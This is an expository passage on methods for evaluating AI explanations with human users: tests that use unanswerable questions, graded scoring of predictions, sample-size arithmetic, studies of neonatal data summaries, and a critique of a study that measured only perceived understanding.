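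Easy material may have this effect more generally. *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (Schuff, Adel and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which easy scientific arguments convinced lay readers more than difficult ones and led them to underestimate the limits of their own knowledge. The comparison between the four explanations is less certain because each had its own questions, and some questions may have been harder than others.

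Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, used questions of this kind to evaluate a remedy. Their 316 participants read explanations of a model that scored applications for a higher credit card limit. The explanations were either feature attributions or curves showing how one applicant's score would change if a single feature changed. One group had only the explanation. A second group could also question a chatbot, which told them when the explanation could not answer their question. A third group's chatbot also showed them an explanation that could. Everyone took the test without the chatbot, and the right answer to six of the ten questions was "cannot tell from this explanation".

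| Correct answers | Explanation only | Chatbot points out limits | Chatbot also shows a suitable explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributions, answerable questions | 67.6% | 79.2% | 80.4% |
| Attributions, unanswerable questions | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| Curves, unanswerable questions | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

A test needs both answerable and unanswerable questions, since a person who always answers "cannot tell" would get every unanswerable one right. With attributions, people's scores on the answerable questions rose. Those scores would have fallen if the chatbots had simply taught people to answer "cannot tell" more often.

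The groups did not differ significantly in how easy they rated the explanations to understand, despite gains of up to 44 points on the unanswerable questions. Among people shown attributions, those whose chatbot only pointed out limits rated the explanation as less detailed than those without a chatbot did. They had learned what it left out, so a lower rating accompanied better understanding.

### Partial credit for near misses

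Forward simulation becomes very hard when a system has many possible outputs. In *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems*, Koujalgi, Anderson and colleagues (2024) had 86 people predict an AI agent's moves in a 36-square version of noughts and crosses. On an empty board, a random guess is right one time in 36. Someone who understands the agent well enough to triple that rate is still wrong 11 times out of 12, so right-or-wrong scoring barely separates them from someone who understands nothing. This floor effect can lead an evaluator to conclude that an explanation does not help when it does.

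Koujalgi and colleagues give partial credit based on how good the agent itself considers each move. Their simplest score is

loss in value = agent's value for its own move − agent's value for the predicted move.

Suppose the agent values a square by its estimated chance of winning minus its chance of losing, and picks a square worth 50 points. A person who predicted a square worth 43 loses 7 points, and one who predicted a square worth −20 loses 70. Right-or-wrong scoring would count both predictions as equally wrong. If two squares are worth the same, a person who predicts the one the agent did not pick loses nothing.

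In *Loss in Value*, Hamid, Dodge and colleagues applied this score to 69 people, who each made 17 predictions using one of two versions of an agent's explanations. Graded scores showed noticeable differences between the versions on six predictions, and right-or-wrong scores on only one. The researchers identified these differences by eye from plots, so some of the six may be due to chance.

They also found a plausible cause in the newer version's list of the five moves that the agent had rated highest on its previous turn. More than a third of the people who had this list said it was useful. It helped with three of the six predictions, when the game continued much as before. In the other three, the latest move had changed the game, and people with the list chose an outdated move from it significantly more often than people without it. Evaluators who relied only on the comments would have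 judged the list a success.

Graded scoring requires that the system assign values to its options or that its outputs have a natural order, such as ranges of risk. Evaluators also need to calculate what guessing would score, because if the system assigns similar values to most options, even a random prediction will lose few points.

### How many questions and how many people

The standard error is how far a score typically lies from its long-run value because of luck. For a person who answers a proportion *p* of questions correctly, it is

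standard error = √(p(1 − p) / number of questions).

At 50% accuracy, the standard error of a person's score is about 11 percentage points with 20 questions and 5.6 with 80, so halving the error takes four times as many questions. This matters when an evaluator has to judge one person. Someone who can predict a system 65% of the time will typically get 13 out of 20, but a person who guesses between two answers does at least that well 13% of the time. With 80 questions, the same ability typically gives 52 right answers, and guessing produces at least that many less than 1% of the time.

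When comparing two explanations, recruiting more people is usually better than asking each person more questions. Suppose people's real accuracy averages 50% and varies with a standard deviation of 15 points. If 50 people answer 20 questions each, the standard error of their average is about 2.6 points. Asking each of them 80 questions lowers it only to 2.3, because the differences between people remain. Asking 200 people 20 questions each requires the same total number of answers but lowers it to 1.3.

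In tests of error detection, only the cases in which the system is wrong count as questions. The nutrition aid was wrong on 6 of 24 plates, so the score of one person who catches half the errors has a standard error of 20 percentage points. A system that errs 5% of the time would need to produce about 400 outputs to make 20 errors. Evaluators therefore add errors, but reviewers who see many mistakes may become more suspicious than they would be at work.

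*Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research* (2023) found that 170 of 206 peer-reviewed papers (82.5%) gave no reason for their sample size. The Explanation Navigator study is an exception. It assumed a medium-sized effect and calculated that an 80% chance of detecting it required 53 people in each of six groups.

### Summaries for neonatal staff

A project may need different measures at different stages, as a series of studies in neonatal intensive care illustrates. Monitors in these units graph a baby's heart rate, temperature, oxygen and other measurements. Researchers in Scotland wanted to know whether written summaries would help doctors and nurses more than the graphs did.

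Law, Freer and colleagues (2005), in *A comparison of graphical and textual presentations of time series data*, tested 40 staff away from the ward. Participants saw recorded data and chose which of 18 actions, such as adjusting the oxygen supply, were appropriate. Half of the cases appeared as graphs and half as text written by human experts. They chose more of the appropriate actions with text and were equally fast with both formats, but most said they preferred the graphs.

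Experts could not write such summaries around the clock, so *When a Graph is Poorer Than 100 Words* (van der Meulen, Logie and colleagues, 2008) tested whether a computer could. In the study, 35 staff saw 24 new cases as graphs, expert text or text from BT-45, a program developed by Portet and colleagues. Staff made the best decisions with the expert text. Their decisions with the computer's text were at least as good as with graphs, but The Psychologist, a British psychology magazine, notes that they were poorer than with the expert text.

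The decision test suited this stage because the claim was that text would help staff choose the right actions, and because recorded cases let the researchers show the same baby's data in all three formats without putting anyone at risk. Each person saw each case in only one format, and the researchers rotated the formats so that none got the easier cases.

However, the text and graphs differed in more than format. The experts left false readings out of the text, such as a sudden drop to zero when a probe fell off, while the graphs still showed them. Testing a third display, with graphs but no false readings, would have shown how much of the advantage came from the words.

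In 2012, Hunter and colleagues asked nurses on the ward to rate summaries of nursing shifts written by a related program. A decision test would have been impractical because nurses on duty can also see the baby and talk to colleagues, so a good decision can't be credited to the summary. Nobody can repeat a shift with a different display, and stopping nurses to question them would take time from patients. But nurses who had just cared for a baby were well placed to notice whether a summary was accurate and whether it left out anything they needed.

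Their ratings were therefore good evidence about accuracy and acceptance in daily use, but weak evidence that the summaries improved care, since most staff in the 2005 experiment had preferred the format with which they chose fewer of the right actions.

### A study that measured only perceived understanding

Readers can use the same steps to judge what a published result supports. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) showed 128 people seven charts and heatmaps that explained AI predictions, such as a person's credit risk or a fault on a circuit board. Participants saw each one alone and with an explanation written by GPT-5.6 Sol, a language model from OpenAI. Each time, they rated two statements from 1 to 5, one about whether they understood how the predictive model worked and one about whether they trusted its prediction.

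The text raised average understanding ratings from 3.61 to 3.96 and trust ratings from 3.76 to 4.01. Both ratings rose in all seven scenarios. An earlier run with 63 other people and an older language model produced similar gains, so the effect on ratings is unlikely to be due to chance.

Many readers will take this to mean that such text helps people understand AI systems. Under the procedure above, testing that claim requires a task, such as using a chart of bicycle rentals to say whether the model would predict more rentals on a warmer day. The charts would provide the correct answers. Truss and colleagues set no such task, so their result can't support the claim.

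The control also limits what the ratings can show, because participants compared a chart with text to a chart without it, and any fluent text might have raised their ratings. Some of the text also promoted the system more than it explained the chart. The researchers had instructed the language model to include relevant improvements in accuracy, and its explanation of the circuit-board heatmap mentioned that such heatmaps had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. This may be a reason to trust the system, but it does not help anyone read the heatmap. Ratings of understanding rose most in that scenario, by 0.53 points.

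People spent about 5% longer on pages with the text, a difference that was not statistically significant, even though they had six more short passages to read. They may have read the text instead of studying the chart, or skimmed both.

Truss and colleagues also found that nearly all of the rise in trust went together with the rise in rated understanding. A generally good impression of the page could have raised both ratings, so this doesn't show that understanding caused the trust. It is also unclear whether more trust was desirable, because the study did not test whether people trusted correct predictions more than incorrect ones.

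The result supports the narrower claim that people feel they understand more and trust predictions more when text accompanies the chart. This finding is useful to a company whose managers ignore its charts because they find them baffling. Truss and colleagues acknowledge that the text may have created an illusion of understanding. For high-stakes uses, they recommend adding comprehension checks, error-detection tasks and measures of reliance.

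### Collecting both kinds of measure

Schuff and colleagues argue that evaluators should treat perceived and actual usefulness as separate qualities and aim for both. An explanation that only seems useful is undesirable, but people will not use a helpful one they dislike. An evaluator who collects both measures can tell these problems apart. If people do well on the test but dislike the explanation, the developer may only need to change its presentation. If they like it but do badly, making it more attractive could make matters worse.

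Adding a rating to a test takes participants a few seconds, but a test takes much more work to add because someone has to write and try out the questions and establish the right answers. In the Explanation Navigator study, sessions averaged 14 minutes and each participant received $6.10, or about $1,950 for the 320 people recruited. Specialists are harder to find. The 24 neonatal cases could take each of the 35 staff up to 72 minutes, or 42 hours in total, and the unit sometimes had to arrange cover.

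People who see their test results often change their ratings of an explanation, so evaluators who want to know how the explanation feels on its own should ask for ratings before the test. Using more measures also raises the chance of a false positive. If an explanation has no effect and an evaluator runs five independent statistical tests, each with a 5% risk of a false positive, the chance of at least one "significant" result is 23%. Evaluators can avoid this problem by choosing in advance which measure will decide the result.

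If a study has no baseline and the evaluator can add only one thing, it should usually be a control group rather than a second measure. Without a baseline, a test score of 70% and a satisfaction rating of 4 out of 5 are equally hard to interpret. Pičulin and colleagues reviewed 607 papers with user studies and found that most lacked a baseline or placebic explanations, did not discuss their limitations and could not be reproduced. Most also used participants and settings that differed from those of real use.
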